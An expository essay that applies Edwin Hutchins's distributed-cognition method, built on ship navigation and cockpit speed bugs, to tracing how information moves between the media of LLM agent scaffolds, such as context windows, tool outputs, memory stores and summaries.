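# Tracing how information moves between media in AI agent scaffolds

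## Hutchins's method and the parts of an AI agent

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies a group of people and their tools as a single information-processing system. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, developed it from fieldwork aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s. Its main statement is his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), much of which describes how a ship's navigation team works out the ship's position.

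The book's central method is to follow one piece of information that the team needs from one physical form to the next, such as from a reading on a dial to a spoken number, then a written entry, then a pencil line. A medium is whatever holds the information at a given moment. A representational state is the arrangement of the medium that stands for something in the task, such as the digits in a log.

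AI agents move information between forms too. A language agent combines a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, with ordinary software that acts on the model's output by opening files, running commands and passing messages. Builders call this software a scaffold or harness. A fact relevant to the agent's task may start in a file, appear in a program's error message, enter the text the model reads and end up in a changed line of code. Hutchins's method looks like a good way to find out where such a fact went, what happened to it along the way and which part of the system was responsible, but whether it is depends on the details of both the ship and the agent.

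### The fix cycle

When Hutchins did his fieldwork, a Navy ship near land had to plot its position on a chart every few minutes. Sailors call a plotted position a fix, and Hutchins calls the routine that produces it the fix cycle.

Suppose a lighthouse lies at a bearing of 060 degrees from the ship, measured clockwise from north. The ship must then be somewhere on the line that runs through the lighthouse in that direction. A bearing on a second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. A third bearing serves as a check. Readings from a moving ship rarely agree perfectly, so the three lines usually form a small triangle, and the navigator takes the ship to be inside it.

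The crew's problem is to get the angle from the world onto the chart. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, and Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, both summarise how Hutchins's crew did this. Put together, and with the lighthouse at 060 as the example, the steps are these:

| Medium | What stands for the direction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The actual angle between north and the lighthouse | A sailor on the side of the ship, the bearing taker, picks out the right landmark |
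| Alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale | A hairline lying over the 60-degree mark | The bearing taker lines up the sight and reads the scale |
| Telephone circuit | The spoken words "zero six zero" | The bearing taker reports the number without talking over anyone else |
| Bearing log | Written digits | The recorder on the bridge writes the number down |
| Speech on the bridge | The spoken number again | The recorder repeats it aloud for the plotter |
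| Hoey, a plotting tool like a protractor | The angle of the tool's arm | The plotter sets the arm to 60 degrees |
| Chart | A pencil line through the printed lighthouse | The plotter draws along the arm |
| Chart | The triangle where three such lines meet | The plotter reads off the position |

The crew repeats the cycle about three minutes later. Blomberg counts about five people in the cycle, while Bazerman counts up to ten in the whole navigation detail, which includes a sailor who measures the depth of the water and others who watch radar and other aids. The crew periodically compares those readings with the visual fix.

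Nearly everything in the table represents the same angle. Its value stays the same from the second row to the seventh while its form changes, and those changes make the job possible. A spoken number can get from the side of the ship to the bridge but is gone a second later, while a written number stays. Neither lets anyone see where the ship is, but lines on a chart do, because they cross at its position. Hutchins calls the process by which a state in one medium brings about a corresponding state in another "propagation". When the form changes on the way, so that different operations become easy or hard, the propagation is also a re-encoding.

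In a passage that Blomberg quotes, Hutchins says that each transformation is trivial for the person who performs it, and that, done in the right order, the transformations make up the computation of the ship's position. Nobody on board performs that computation alone, and Bazerman notes that nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment.

The three-minute interval pays off a second time when the navigator wants the ship's speed. Hutchins (2007), in *Enaction, imagination, and insight*, explains the trick. A nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards, so a ship making *v* knots covers about 2,000*v* yards in an hour. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, and in that time the ship covers about 100*v* yards. The speed in knots is therefore the distance between two successive fixes in hundreds of yards. The navigator spans the two fixes with a pair of dividers, carries the dividers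 over to the chart's yard scale, finds that the far point rests on 1500, ignores the last two zeros and has the answer: 15 knots. There was a division in there, distance by time, and nobody did it. The choice of interval and the units of the scale took care of it beforehand. (A nautical mile is in fact nearer 2,025 yards, so the answer comes out a little over one per cent high.)

The route information takes is separate from the number of people who share the work. A navigation manual's chapter on *Piloting* notes that a military navigator may have bearing takers and someone to keep the bearing book, while a civilian navigator must often take and plot the bearings alone, skipping any nonessential steps. A lone navigator doesn't need the telephone circuit but still has to get the angle from the sight to the chart.

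### Why take the whole crew

Psychologists who study problem solving normally study one person at a time. Hutchins instead studied the navigation team and its instruments as a single system, partly for a practical reason about evidence. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins writes that anyone explaining how an individual processes information has to infer what happens inside the person, because it can't be observed. In a larger system, an investigator can directly observe many of the representations the system uses, because they are on tables and dials.

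The cockpit study shows how much an observer can learn this way. An airliner coming in to land slows down in stages, and at each stage the pilots must extend panels on the wings before the speed falls below a safe minimum, which depends on the aircraft's weight. On the MD-80, the jet Hutchins describes, one pilot reads the weight from a display, opens a booklet of printed cards to the page for that weight and props it where both pilots can see it. The pilot then slides four small markers around the rim of each airspeed dial to match speeds on the card. At 122,000 pounds, the markers go to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. An observer in the spare seat can photograph the weight display, the open booklet and the marker positions.

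The pilots may well remember the speeds too. Hutchins counts their memories as further media in the system, though he has to assume them because he cannot see them. He first describes the procedure as a pilot would, then describes the representations outside the pilots and what happens to them. He asks what must be going on in the pilots' heads last, when the outside description has already narrowed the options a good deal. Someone who began with the heads might have credited the pilots with remembering numbers that were stored in the booklet and the markers.

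This reason for starting with the whole system does not depend on any view about what minds are, although Hutchins holds one. He treats the crew as a cognitive system in its own right, with properties that its members lack, and philosophers have argued about that claim ever since. Blomberg distinguishes it from the claim that the crew and its instruments carry out a computation, which many of Hutchins's critics accept.

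The larger unit is not always the right one. Hutchins insists that the investigator should not fix the boundary in advance. For some phenomena the skin is the right boundary, for others a whole person is already too large a unit, and for others a boundary at the skin cuts through the interactions that need explaining. In *Distributed cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) decide what belongs to a process by which elements work together in it, wherever those elements are. They also allow for distribution in time, in which the products of earlier events change what later ones involve. The printed speed cards are an example, since somebody worked out those numbers long before the flight.

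The method, which Hollan and colleagues call cognitive ethnography, is demanding. It centres on events, so the investigator has to be there or have a recording. The investigator also needs real expertise in the work under study, because someone who cannot read a chart will not notice which marks on it matter. An agent's run log is the kind of automatic record that Hollan and colleagues predicted would become an increasingly important source of data where people work with computers.

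The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, raised a harder problem as soon as the book came out. He greatly admired the book and took its main lesson to be that one should follow representations as they change and leave mental events alone. But he complained that Hutchins never says precisely what passes from one medium to the next. Where the book should specify how media come into coordination, it has people acting as "glue" and "tissue". The complaint seems fair. The omission may not matter much on a ship, where anyone can see that the 060 in the log is the 060 from the telephone, but it matters a lot more in a system where a summary of a summary replaces the original text.

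### How a language agent runs

The basic event in an agent is the model call, in which the scaffold sends the model a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words, in numerical form) and the model returns more tokens. The context window is the sequence the model can read in one call, and it has a maximum length. Apart from a cache that avoids repeated calculation, the model keeps nothing about the task between calls. For the tenth call to use something from the second, the scaffold has to put it into the tenth call's context.

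A model on its own can only produce text. To let it use tools, the scaffold includes in the context a list of them, each with a name and the arguments it takes. A tool for reading files, for example, takes the file's path as an argument. When the model's output contains a tool call in the agreed format, the scaffold extracts the call, checks that the agent has permission, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Then it calls the model again. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a long review of how people build these systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as a cycle of perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. They add that scaffolds in regular use limit the loop, for example with a maximum number of steps or a ceiling on cost, because an agent can otherwise run indefinitely.

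Agents can keep information outside the loop, most simply in files on disk. Many also have memory stores, from which the scaffold copies entries that look relevant into the context. Zhou and colleagues sort the contents of these stores into the state of the current task, records of earlier runs, general knowledge and facts about particular users. An agent can also hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which is another series of model calls with its own context window. The sub-agent starts from whatever the scaffold passes to it, usually a message containing the task, and sends a message back when it finishes.

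All of this has to fit in the context window. When the window fills up, the scaffold may drop older material or compact the history by replacing it with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. The scaffold may also leave out detailed instructions until the task requires them.

For example, a user asks an agent to repair a failing test in a shop's software. A function in `prices.py` should take a tenth off a price when the discount rate is 0.1, but it computes `price - rate` when it should multiply.

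On the first call, the context holds the scaffold's standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request. The model outputs a tool call to read `prices.py`, and the scaffold opens the file and copies its text into the context. On the second call, the model outputs a command to run the test. The scaffold starts a new process, in which the Python interpreter loads the file from disk and calculates 100 minus 0.1. The answer, 99.9, is stored as a pattern of bits in that process's memory. The test compares it with the correct figure, 90, and prints a line of text containing both numbers because they differ. The process then ends and the contents of its memory are lost, but the scaffold has captured the printed line and adds it to the context.

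On the third call, the model's input includes the text of the function and the line with 99.9 and 90. The model outputs an edit that replaces `price - rate` with `price * (1 - rate)`, and the scaffold changes the file on disk. On the fourth call, the model outputs the command to run the test again. A new process loads the edited file, gets 90, and prints that the test passed. On the fifth call, the model writes a short report to the user with no tool call, and the loop stops.

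The 99.9 is easy to follow as Hutchins would follow a bearing. It goes from a process's memory to a printed line, then to a string that the scaffold holds, then to tokens in the context window. Somewhere in the third call it presumably contributes to a diagnosis, and the call produces a line of code that does not contain the number. Printing the number is a familiar kind of re-encoding, which turns bits that only a running program could use into text that a language model can use.

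After the edit in this example, the disk has the new version of the function, but the context window still has the old text from the first tool result, along with a record of the edit. If later steps rely on the old text, the agent may work from a state of the file that no longer exists. Someone who looked only at the disk or only at the model would miss this problem.

### How far the comparison holds

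Hutchins's practical argument applies well to agents. Zhou and colleagues report that agent systems in production keep structured logs of every model call, tool call and memory access. An investigator with such a log can see most of what an observer on the bridge could, and can replay it. What happens within a model call is harder to work out. The model's internal numbers can be measured, unlike a sailor's thoughts, but they are hard to interpret, and the log records only the call's input and output. It therefore doesn't show how the model reached the diagnosis in the third call.

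The navigation team spreads its information over several media that more than one person can see or hear, whereas a model call is affected during a run only by what enters its context window. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, stresses how much this shared access helps the team. Members have often worked in each other's positions, can observe one another's work, and step in when something goes wrong, so the team survives the failure of any one person. A sub-agent cannot pick up a missing fact by observing other agents in this way, because the fact has to be placed in its context.

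Latour also objected that Hutchins sometimes writes as though the navigators simply match the chart against the world. The landmarks they sight are partly the work of the same body of engineers and cartographers who made the chart, so the world has been partly prepared before the navigators take the first bearing. This objection has some force for agents too. In the example, a programmer chose to have the test print the expected and actual values side by side. If it had printed only "failed", the 99.9 would never have left the process. A trace that begins at the context window misses the decisions that determined what could reach it.

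Some researchers have already applied distributed cognition to agents. Zhou and colleagues organise their review around externalisation, their term for moving burdens out of the model and into structures around it. Memory stores keep state over time. Skills, which are written procedures that the agent can load, save the model from working out afresh how to do a familiar job. Protocols, the fixed formats for calling tools and other agents, save it from inventing a format each time. Their guiding idea comes from Donald Norman, who argued that tools for thinking change the task and leave the user's abilities much as they were. A shopping list, for example, lets a shopper recognise what to buy instead of having to recall it. Similarly, a document in the context window gives the model a fact that it would otherwise have to produce from its training.

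Considering the harness as a whole, Zhou and colleagues write that an agent can be understood in exactly Hutchins's terms, with its intelligence spread over the model's parameters, the memory stores, the tools, the protocols and other parts. Yet they say early on that they want only the engineering insight from this tradition, which is that where one draws the line between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance. They decline its "stronger ontological claims" about what minds are. These positions are in tension, because they also say that agency is not located in the model alone, which is already a claim about what the agent is. Still, the modest version is enough for tracing, which needs only the claim that the parts hold and transform representations of the task.

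A survey of an agent's parts also doesn't show what happens to a particular piece of information, as a trace does. Zhou and colleagues classify each component by the burden it takes off the model. In their terms, the test command in the example passes through a protocol and its result becomes part of the working context. That would still be true if the scaffold had cut off the end of the printed line and lost the 99.9. Someone has to follow the number to find out whether it was lost. The review is most helpful here as a list of places to look. It notes that summaries drift, and that an agent whose memory store returns the wrong entries is as badly off as if it had never stored the right ones. Finding out how often such problems occur and how much harm they do requires measurement, which can draw on Hutchins's method and on separate experiments on the parts of agents.

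## What counts as a representation, and the media that hold it

The 99.9 in the failing test was easy to follow because its digits stayed the same from the printed line onwards. Much of what an agent handles changes form. A model paraphrases an error, a file path replaces the file's text, or a script on disk would produce the answer if run. Whether the information is still there in such cases depends on what counts as a representation.

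Hutchins defines a representational state in *Cognition in the Wild* as "a configuration of the elements in a medium that can be interpreted as a ..." (quoted by Perry in *Some simple definitions in Distributed Cognition (DCog)*). This is circular, since it explains a representational state in terms of representation, and it doesn't specify who must be able to interpret it. Miłkowski and Wachowski (2022), in *Hutchins w obronie interdyscyplinarnych badań nad poznaniem*, gloss the term as a state of a material carrier, in the brain or outside it, that denotes or describes the objects of a cognitive process. Their gloss avoids the circularity but depends entirely on what "denotes" means.

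Tracing can use a more modest definition. A medium is a physical or digital thing that can be in several distinguishable states and stays in one long enough for something to read it. A state of the medium is representational if some reader can treat differences in that state as differences in something else that matters to the task. A full description therefore names the medium, its state, what the state stands for and the reader. For example, a marker at 227 on the rim of an airspeed dial stands for a minimum safe speed to a pilot, but not to a passenger who doesn't know what it means.

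### Shannon information and mental content

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities. If message *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the average information in a message is H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits. For 360 equally likely bearings, that is log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of the measure, so a bearing on a lighthouse and a bearing on a water tower have the same number of bits.

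The airliner example shows how much Shannon's measure of information can differ from what a crew needs. The weight display in Hutchins's cockpit reads 121,600 pounds, and the pilots use the speed card for 122,000. If the display works in hundreds of pounds and there is a card for every 2,000, twenty possible readings lead to each card. Going from the display to the card then discards log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, if the readings are equally likely, but the pilots lose nothing they need. The card gives them the speeds at which to change the shape of the wing, which they could not know from the weight alone. By Shannon's measure, though, the card adds no information for someone who already has the weight and the booklet, because each weight has exactly one set of speeds.

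A representational state need not be a thought. Zhang and Patel (2006), in *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, use the example of multiplying 965 by 273 on paper. The paper holds the shapes of the digits and the positions of the partial products. The person supplies the rest, including the multiplication tables, the procedure and the knowledge that "5" means five. Zhang and Patel take no position on whether the person and paper together think or are aware.

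The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are among the critics who accept that a crew and its instruments compute. Blomberg reports that they hold that cognition proper happens only in brains, as a matter of contingent fact. On their view, the digits on a speed card can be part of a computation without anyone having to say that the card believes something.

### The cockpit's speeds

On the ship, the same angle moves from one medium to the next. In the cockpit, the input is a weight and the output is a wing setting, so what the states represent changes along the way.

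About half an hour before landing, when the crew is not yet busy, the pilot who is not flying reads the speeds aloud from the open card. The pilot flying repeats them so that the other pilot can catch a mishearing. Each pilot then sets four markers, called speed bugs, on their own dial. The bug at 227 knots marks the slowest safe speed for manoeuvring with the wing in its cruising shape. The bug at 177 marks the minimum once the slats, the panels on the wing's front edge, are out. The bug at 152 marks the minimum with the flaps on the rear edge also out, at 15 degrees, and the bug at 128 marks the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees.

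Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft slows and the needle moves back towards 227. As the needle nears the bug, the pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", the name of the setting with the slats out and the flaps still in. The other pilot moves the flap handle to the matching label, and the slats come out. The crew cannot extend everything early to be safe, because the air puts too much load on the panels at high speed.

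The media in this chain differ greatly in how long they last, who can access them and how easily they are disturbed. The printed booklet lasts for the life of the aircraft, and nothing the crew does alters it. Someone could mislay it, but the operating manual has the same figures. The open card serves for the rest of the flight, and both pilots can see it. It also records the weight the crew chose, which they can check against the display a few inches above. A spoken number is gone at once, but it reaches a pilot whose eyes are busy. The bugs apply to a single approach and stay put through interruptions. The pilots' memories last for an unknown time, and a pilot rehearsing a number can easily lose it to another task that uses the same sense.

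Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call speed bugs memory aids, as people in aviation commonly do. A pilot without bugs has to remember a speed, read the number under the needle and compare the two. A pilot with bugs checks whether the needle is close to one, and needs to remember only which wing setting goes with which bug. The bugs change the task so that it needs less memory, but they don't improve the pilot's memory. Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. One can accept his account of the task without accepting this conclusion, which depends on what counts as remembering.

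A later criticism is that the case leaves out the pilots' bodies. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, recorded pilots thinking aloud and had other pilots comment on recordings of their own simulator sessions. They found that much of flying consists of practised sequences of movement, which they call kinetic melodies. These become visible when pilots fly more than one type of aircraft, because a sequence learned in one cockpit can start in another where it does not fit. They use such mismatches to explain how crews miss speeds.

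The criticism seems right about the cockpit paper, although Hutchins called his account there stylised, and his later *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* focuses on bodily engagement with objects. The criticism also exposes a limit of the definition. A practised movement may come at the right moment without any state that represents a speed, and a trace limited to such states will miss it. The closest equivalent in an agent is probably a habit the model learned in training, such as a preference for one format of tool call.

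### The media of an agent

Zhou and colleagues map the research on agents onto three layers: the model's weights, its context and the harness. Tracing needs a finer division because a file and a variable in a running program both belong to the harness, but only the file survives if the program crashes. The table applies Hutchins's questions to each place that can hold an agent's information. Products differ, so the entries describe the usual case.

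| Medium | How long it lasts | Who can read it | What can overwrite or remove it | What reading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | One call, after which the scaffold assembles the next | The model, the scaffold and anyone with a full log | The scaffold, by dropping or compacting older material | Space and computation for every token, in every call that includes it |
| Reasoning text, which the model writes before an answer or tool call | The current call, and later ones if the scaffold keeps it | The model; users only if the provider shows it | Scaffolds that drop the reasoning from earlier turns | Time to write it, then the same as other context |
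| Tool output | Until the scaffold passes it on, unless it saves a copy | The scaffold, then the model | A length limit that cuts off part of it | Tokens for whatever enters the context |
| File | Until something changes or deletes it | Any person, program or agent with permission | Anyone with permission to write | A tool call, plus tokens for the part that comes back |
| Program variable | Until the program reassigns it or ends | The running program, or a debugger | The next assignment | Almost nothing for the program; the model needs a printout |
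| Message to another agent | As long as the recipient's context includes it | The recipient and the scaffold | Compaction at the recipient's end | Tokens in the recipient's window |
| Memory store | From one task to the next | Any agent that the scaffold allows to search it | Updates and deletions | A search, which may return the wrong entry, plus tokens |
| KV cache, the stored results of processing earlier tokens | Usually minutes to hours | The same model, when a new input begins with the same tokens | The server, to free space; a changed token spoils everything after it | Less than processing the tokens again |
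| Weights, the numbers that training sets | As long as the model version is in use | The model, in every call; nobody can look up a fact in them as in a file | Further training | No space in the context |

The context window is an unusual medium because the model, its main reader, has limited information about its state. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) argues that a model cannot reliably infer from its input how large a block of text is, how recently it arrived or how much room remains. The paper's system, VISTA, gives the model a ledger of these facts, updated after every tool result. It also lets the model move blocks out to files and read them back unchanged. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long tasks, an agent using Gemini-3-Flash solved 17 in an ordinary loop and 38 with VISTA. The files account for some of the gain, but tests that removed parts of the system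 in turn showed that the ledger also contributed.

They also point out that ordinary scaffolds don't distinguish between what the model can see now, what the system has kept exactly, and what the agent could retrieve later. For example, the model can see a summary in its context, but that summary may be the only surviving version of the information. A file can remain intact even when it is outside the context.

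Shannon's measure is the right tool here because it limits what any later step could recover. Suppose the history consists of *N* independent blocks of *k* random bits each, and the context has room for *B* bits. The agent compresses the history and only then learns which block, chosen at random, it has to reproduce exactly. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent with only the compressed version succeeds with probability at most *B*/(*Nk*) + 1/*k*. With 100 blocks of 1,000 bits and room for 10,000, that is 10.1 per cent. An agent that has stored the blocks in files succeeds every time if the instruction, a short handle for each block and one recovered block fit in the context. Summaries usually do better on real tasks, because whoever writes the summary can often guess what will matter.

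Even an exact copy of a tool's output can be incomplete. If the tool returned only the first page of its results, the archive contains only that page.

### When two states have the same content

Two files with identical bytes have the same content in the strictest sense, and a program can check this. But the spoken words "two two seven", the printed digits and the position of a bug share no bytes, and a trace must be able to link them as versions of the same thing.

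To decide whether two states represent the same thing, it works better to ask when each would be wrong than to ask whether a reader can work out each from the other. If the minimum speed for this aircraft were really 235 knots, the printed 227 and the bug at 227 would both be wrong for the same reason, but the weight on the card could still be right. The other test would count the weight and the speeds as representing the same thing, because anyone with the booklet can work out either from the other.

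The task has to determine how precise this test is. For example, 121,600 and 122,000 pounds are different weights, but they lead to the same choice of speed card.

Two states can have exactly the same content and not be equally useful. Hutchins's *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* compares the round airspeed dial with the vertical tape of numbers that replaced it in many cockpits. Both show the speed accurately. The dial looks different when the aircraft is fast and when it is slow, and it always shows the whole range of operating speeds, so a pilot can judge the speed out of the corner of an eye. The tape looks much the same at any speed, so the pilot has to look straight at it and read the number. Many pilots indicated that something was missing from the tape but couldn't explain what.

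For agents, the question of content comes up most often with paraphrase. The failing test printed a line containing 99.9 and 90. Suppose a later summary reads "the discount test fails because the price is too high". That is true, and it is enough for a step that has to decide whether the code needs fixing. But it would also be true if the function had returned 95. The summary omits the figure 99.9, which reveals the mistake because it is exactly 100 minus 0.1. So whether a paraphrase keeps the content depends on which distinctions the next step needs.

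A file path is also a representation, but it represents a place on the disk rather than the file's contents. The string `prices.py` stays the same when the agent rewrites the function in that file. Similarly, the cockpit label "VNAV SPD" gives the autopilot's active mode, but the crew has to consult two further pages on the flight computer to find that mode's target speeds and altitudes.

A script that would compute a value is harder to classify, because the script and its inputs already determine the answer, so running it adds no information in Shannon's sense. Pilots of the older DC-10 faced the same situation when they had to work out a descent rate. With 30 nautical miles to go at 300 knots, they had six minutes, and with 12,000 feet to lose, they needed to descend at 2,000 feet a minute. They had the inputs, but nothing in the cockpit represented the 2,000 until a pilot did the two divisions.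 It seems best to treat scripts in the same way. The corrected line in `prices.py` represents a rule for calculating prices, and the 90 becomes a representational state when a process runs that rule. One could instead call the 90 implicit in the script, but would then have to record separately whether anything has run it, because an agent can't act on a result until it has one.

The information available from a screenshot of text depends on the reader. A person can read the words, and a model that accepts images usually can too, though it may misread a digit. A text-only model can't read the image at all. A program that searches files for a word won't find it in the screenshot, because the file stores only the colours of pixels.

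### Whose representation it is

Designers and users can disagree about what a state stands for, and the user may be the better guide. Besides the four speed bugs, the airspeed dial has an orange one that shows the target speed, with a base about ten knots wide at landing speeds. Pilots are supposed to call out any deviation of more than five knots from the target. Hutchins found that they use the base as a measure of five knots either way, so they need not subtract. If the needle points at any part of the bug, the speed is close enough. An engineer who had written the specification for the Boeing version told Hutchins that it did not give the width of the base. The drawings set that width so that the bug would be easy to find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale.

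The same goes for software. In the line `price * (1 - rate)`, the programmer takes `rate` to be a discount. The Python interpreter does the arithmetic and would do the same if `rate` were a tax. The model, reading the line as text, may connect `rate` with discounts because of its training or a comment in the file. A trace should therefore name the reader at each step, because "the program had the discount rate" and "the model had the discount rate" can each be true without the other.

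A state represents something when a later step depends on the state being right about it. It isn't enough for a later step to use the state. Suppose a tool returns 50,000 tokens of irrelevant output, which fills the context and causes the scaffold to compact it. The output affects what happens next, but only through its length. Similarly, a door latch responds reliably to a key without representing one. Both cases seem to lack the possibility of error. By contrast, if somebody sets a speed bug at 217 instead of 227, the pilots will extend the slats too late because they take the bug to mark the limit.

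There are serious alternatives to this answer. The wording that Perry quotes, taken literally, requires only that somebody could interpret the state. Meaning then doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, which is an advantage, but with a suitable code one can interpret almost anything as almost anything. Adams and Aizawa would raise a different objection. They hold that marks on paper get their meaning from people's conventions, while thoughts have meaning of their own. On that view, the bug means 227 only because pilots take it to, and whether a model can be a reader in the same sense is a separate question. Someone tracing information can accept that files and messages get their meaning from conventions, since people wrote those conventions. It is less clear how to treat the KV cache, whose contents follow no convention that anybody chose.

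Others treat the vocabulary as a tool. Blomberg cites Perry's suggestion that distributed cognition is a way of representing systems for analysis, not a true description of them. Hutchins has moved some way toward this view. Miłkowski and Wachowski quote him as writing in 2014 that the approach is a way of looking at the world and makes no claims about its nature. This position suits an engineer, but some traces are still better than others, because whether the edit would have come out differently without the 99.9 is a matter of fact, regardless of what we call the 99.9.

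The last hard case is a file that no later step reads, such as a `notes.md` where the agent wrote its diagnosis. A state counts as a representation if a reader in the system could use it, and would use it correctly. Requiring the state to be in use as well seems too strict. On most flights nobody opens the backup tables in the operating manual, and it would be strange if their figures began to stand for speeds only on the day somebody lost the booklet. But a state is on the path the information took only if something read it. If nothing read the notes, the diagnosis reached the agent's final edit some other way, even if the notes match the edit word for word.

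## How information passes from one medium to another

A diagnosis in a notes file doesn't reach any other medium until something reads the file. Hutchins calls the spread that follows propagation. As Perry quotes him, a state spreads by "bringing the states of the media in to coordination with one another". Under this definition nothing has to travel between the media, even though the word "propagation" suggests that something does.

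A navigator measures the distance between two fixes on a chart by adjusting the dividers until they span it. The distance is then in both the chart and the dividers, although no signal passed from one to the other. In a mailing-list post about Hutchins's ideas, Cole (2000) picks out a passage in which Hutchins rejects the idea of coded information moving across boundaries and prefers to speak of "entrainment, coordination, and resonance" between a person and the surroundings. Those terms suit dividers better than they suit agents, where most transfers between media consist of one program passing a string to another.

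Both fit a simpler idea of propagation, in which one state brings about a corresponding state in another medium. The states correspond if any difference in the first that mattered to the task would have led to a matching difference in the second. This partly answers Latour's complaint that Hutchins never says what passes between media. Perhaps nothing has to pass between them, as long as the second state depends on the first in this way.

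Copying is propagation in which the form stays the same, as when a program duplicates a file. Sending is one way to propagate information, but it can fail. A bearing taker who reports 060 into a dead telephone sends the bearing without propagating it. Much the same happens when a scaffold puts a file in a sub-agent's folder without telling the sub-agent.

Computing is harder to separate, because Hutchins defines it as the propagation of representational state across media, which makes both the whole fix cycle and a phone call computations. But *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition* (Halverson, 2002) quotes another sentence from the same book, in which he lists the creation and transformation of states alongside their propagation. The longer list is more useful for tracing because it distinguishes relaying a value from calculating one. Relaying 060 by telephone preserves what the state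 represents, whereas subtracting 0.1 from 100 produces a state that represents something neither input did. An error in a relayed number therefore comes from the line, while an error in a calculated number may come from the formula.

In Halverson's example, someone calls a company's personnel hotline to confirm that a person works there. For each moment of the call, Halverson notes the agent (a person or a device), the state and its medium, and whether the agent creates the state or passes it on. Joan, who takes the call, hears a social security number, types it into a call-tracking record, reads it off the screen and writes it on a piece of paper. The employment database is not compatible with the computer on Joan's desk, so Joan carries the paper about three metres to a shared terminal.

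### A radio frequency in four forms

Hutchins and Tove Klausen followed a radio frequency through a similar chain in their study of an airline crew in a flight simulator. An air traffic controller tells the crew to contact the next control centre on "one thirty two point eight". A crew member replies "thirty two eight". The number next appears as "one three two eight", and finally as 132.80 on the radio's dial.

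All four stand for 132.8 megahertz. The reply drops the leading digit and the decimal point but loses no information, because civil aviation's voice channels run from 118 to just under 137 megahertz. Every frequency in that band begins with a one, and only one position for the point gives a frequency within it. "One three two eight" restores the leading digit and splits "thirty two" into the separate digits a person needs to set the dial, but it still omits the point. The dial shows the point and adds a zero that nobody spoke, because the radio has to be set to the hundredth and the spoken versions leave the hundredths implied.

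No two of the four match character by character. What stays the same is the station the aircraft would reach.

The reply is also a check, which pilots and controllers call a readback. The controller hears "thirty two eight" and can compare it with the frequency they gave. If the pilot had heard "thirty two nine", the controller could have corrected it before anyone touched the dial. This works because the controller still has the original and knows radio usage well enough to accept a shortened version. But the readback tests only what the pilot heard. If the pilot says "thirty two eight" and then dials 132.30, the readback is still correct, and the crew discovers the mistake when nobody answers or the wrong person does.

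### Eight transfers in an agent

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides an agent's information among four stores. The working context is the model's input together with its KV cache. The session history is the full transcript of a run, which the scaffold keeps outside the context. Persistent memory lasts from one run to the next, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, processes and web pages. A transfer is a single movement of information from one store to another. Shah and Kathrotia name eight kinds, including the hand-over to a sub-agent with its own context. The last column of the table describes the usual arrangement.

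| Transfer | What goes in | What comes out | What does the re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool's result, such as a printed line or a file's text | A block of tokens in the context | Fixed code, unless the tool itself uses a model |
| Context assembly | Standing instructions, rule files, tool descriptions, recalled memories | The input for the next model call | Fixed code, though a model may help choose the memories |
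| Compaction | The history so far and an instruction to summarise it | A shorter history | A model, or fixed code if the scaffold only deletes |
| Memory write | Part of the context or the session history | An entry that later runs can find | Usually a model |
| Consolidation | Several memory entries | Fewer, merged entries | Usually a model |
| Action | A tool call in the model's output | A changed file or a sent request | The model composes the call and fixed code carries it out |
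| Delegation | A task and part of what the parent agent has | The sub-agent's starting context, and later its reply | Usually a model, in both directions |
| Rollback | A saved snapshot | Files, history and memory as they were | Fixed code |

Suppose the user who wanted the discount test repaired had also told the agent to leave `tax.py` alone until Friday's audit. This is a side constraint, a standing instruction about how to do the task.

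Observation and context assembly would hardly affect that sentence, because the scaffold would copy it word for word into the model's input, alongside the test output. When these transfers lose information, they do so according to a fixed rule. For example, the scaffold in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) cuts off the output of each block of code at 20,000 characters, so an error message that begins at character 20,001 never reaches the model.

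However, an instruction isn't enforced just because it reaches the model word for word. If the constraint were in a rule file, context assembly would load it as advice to the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of such files in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the scaffold, so they depended entirely on the model's compliance.

In compaction the sentence may meet a paraphraser for the first time. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, set out the step exactly. Let *I* be the system prompt and task instruction, *a*ᵢ the model's response at step *i*, and *o*ᵢ what the environment returned. Before step *t*, the context is

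*h*ₜ = (*I*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁).

When this reaches a set length, the scaffold adds an instruction to summarise and the model writes a summary *m*ₜ. The new context is

*h*′ₜ = (*I*, *m*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋ₖ, *o*ₜ₋ₖ, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁).

The compaction step keeps the task instruction (*I*) and the last *k* steps word for word and replaces everything between them with a summary. In the experiments, *k* was 1. The next compaction takes the old summary and the steps after it as input. A constraint in the user's opening request is part of *I*, so it is kept unchanged. If the user added the same sentence half an hour later, it would fall in the part being summarised, and the summariser could keep, reword or omit it.

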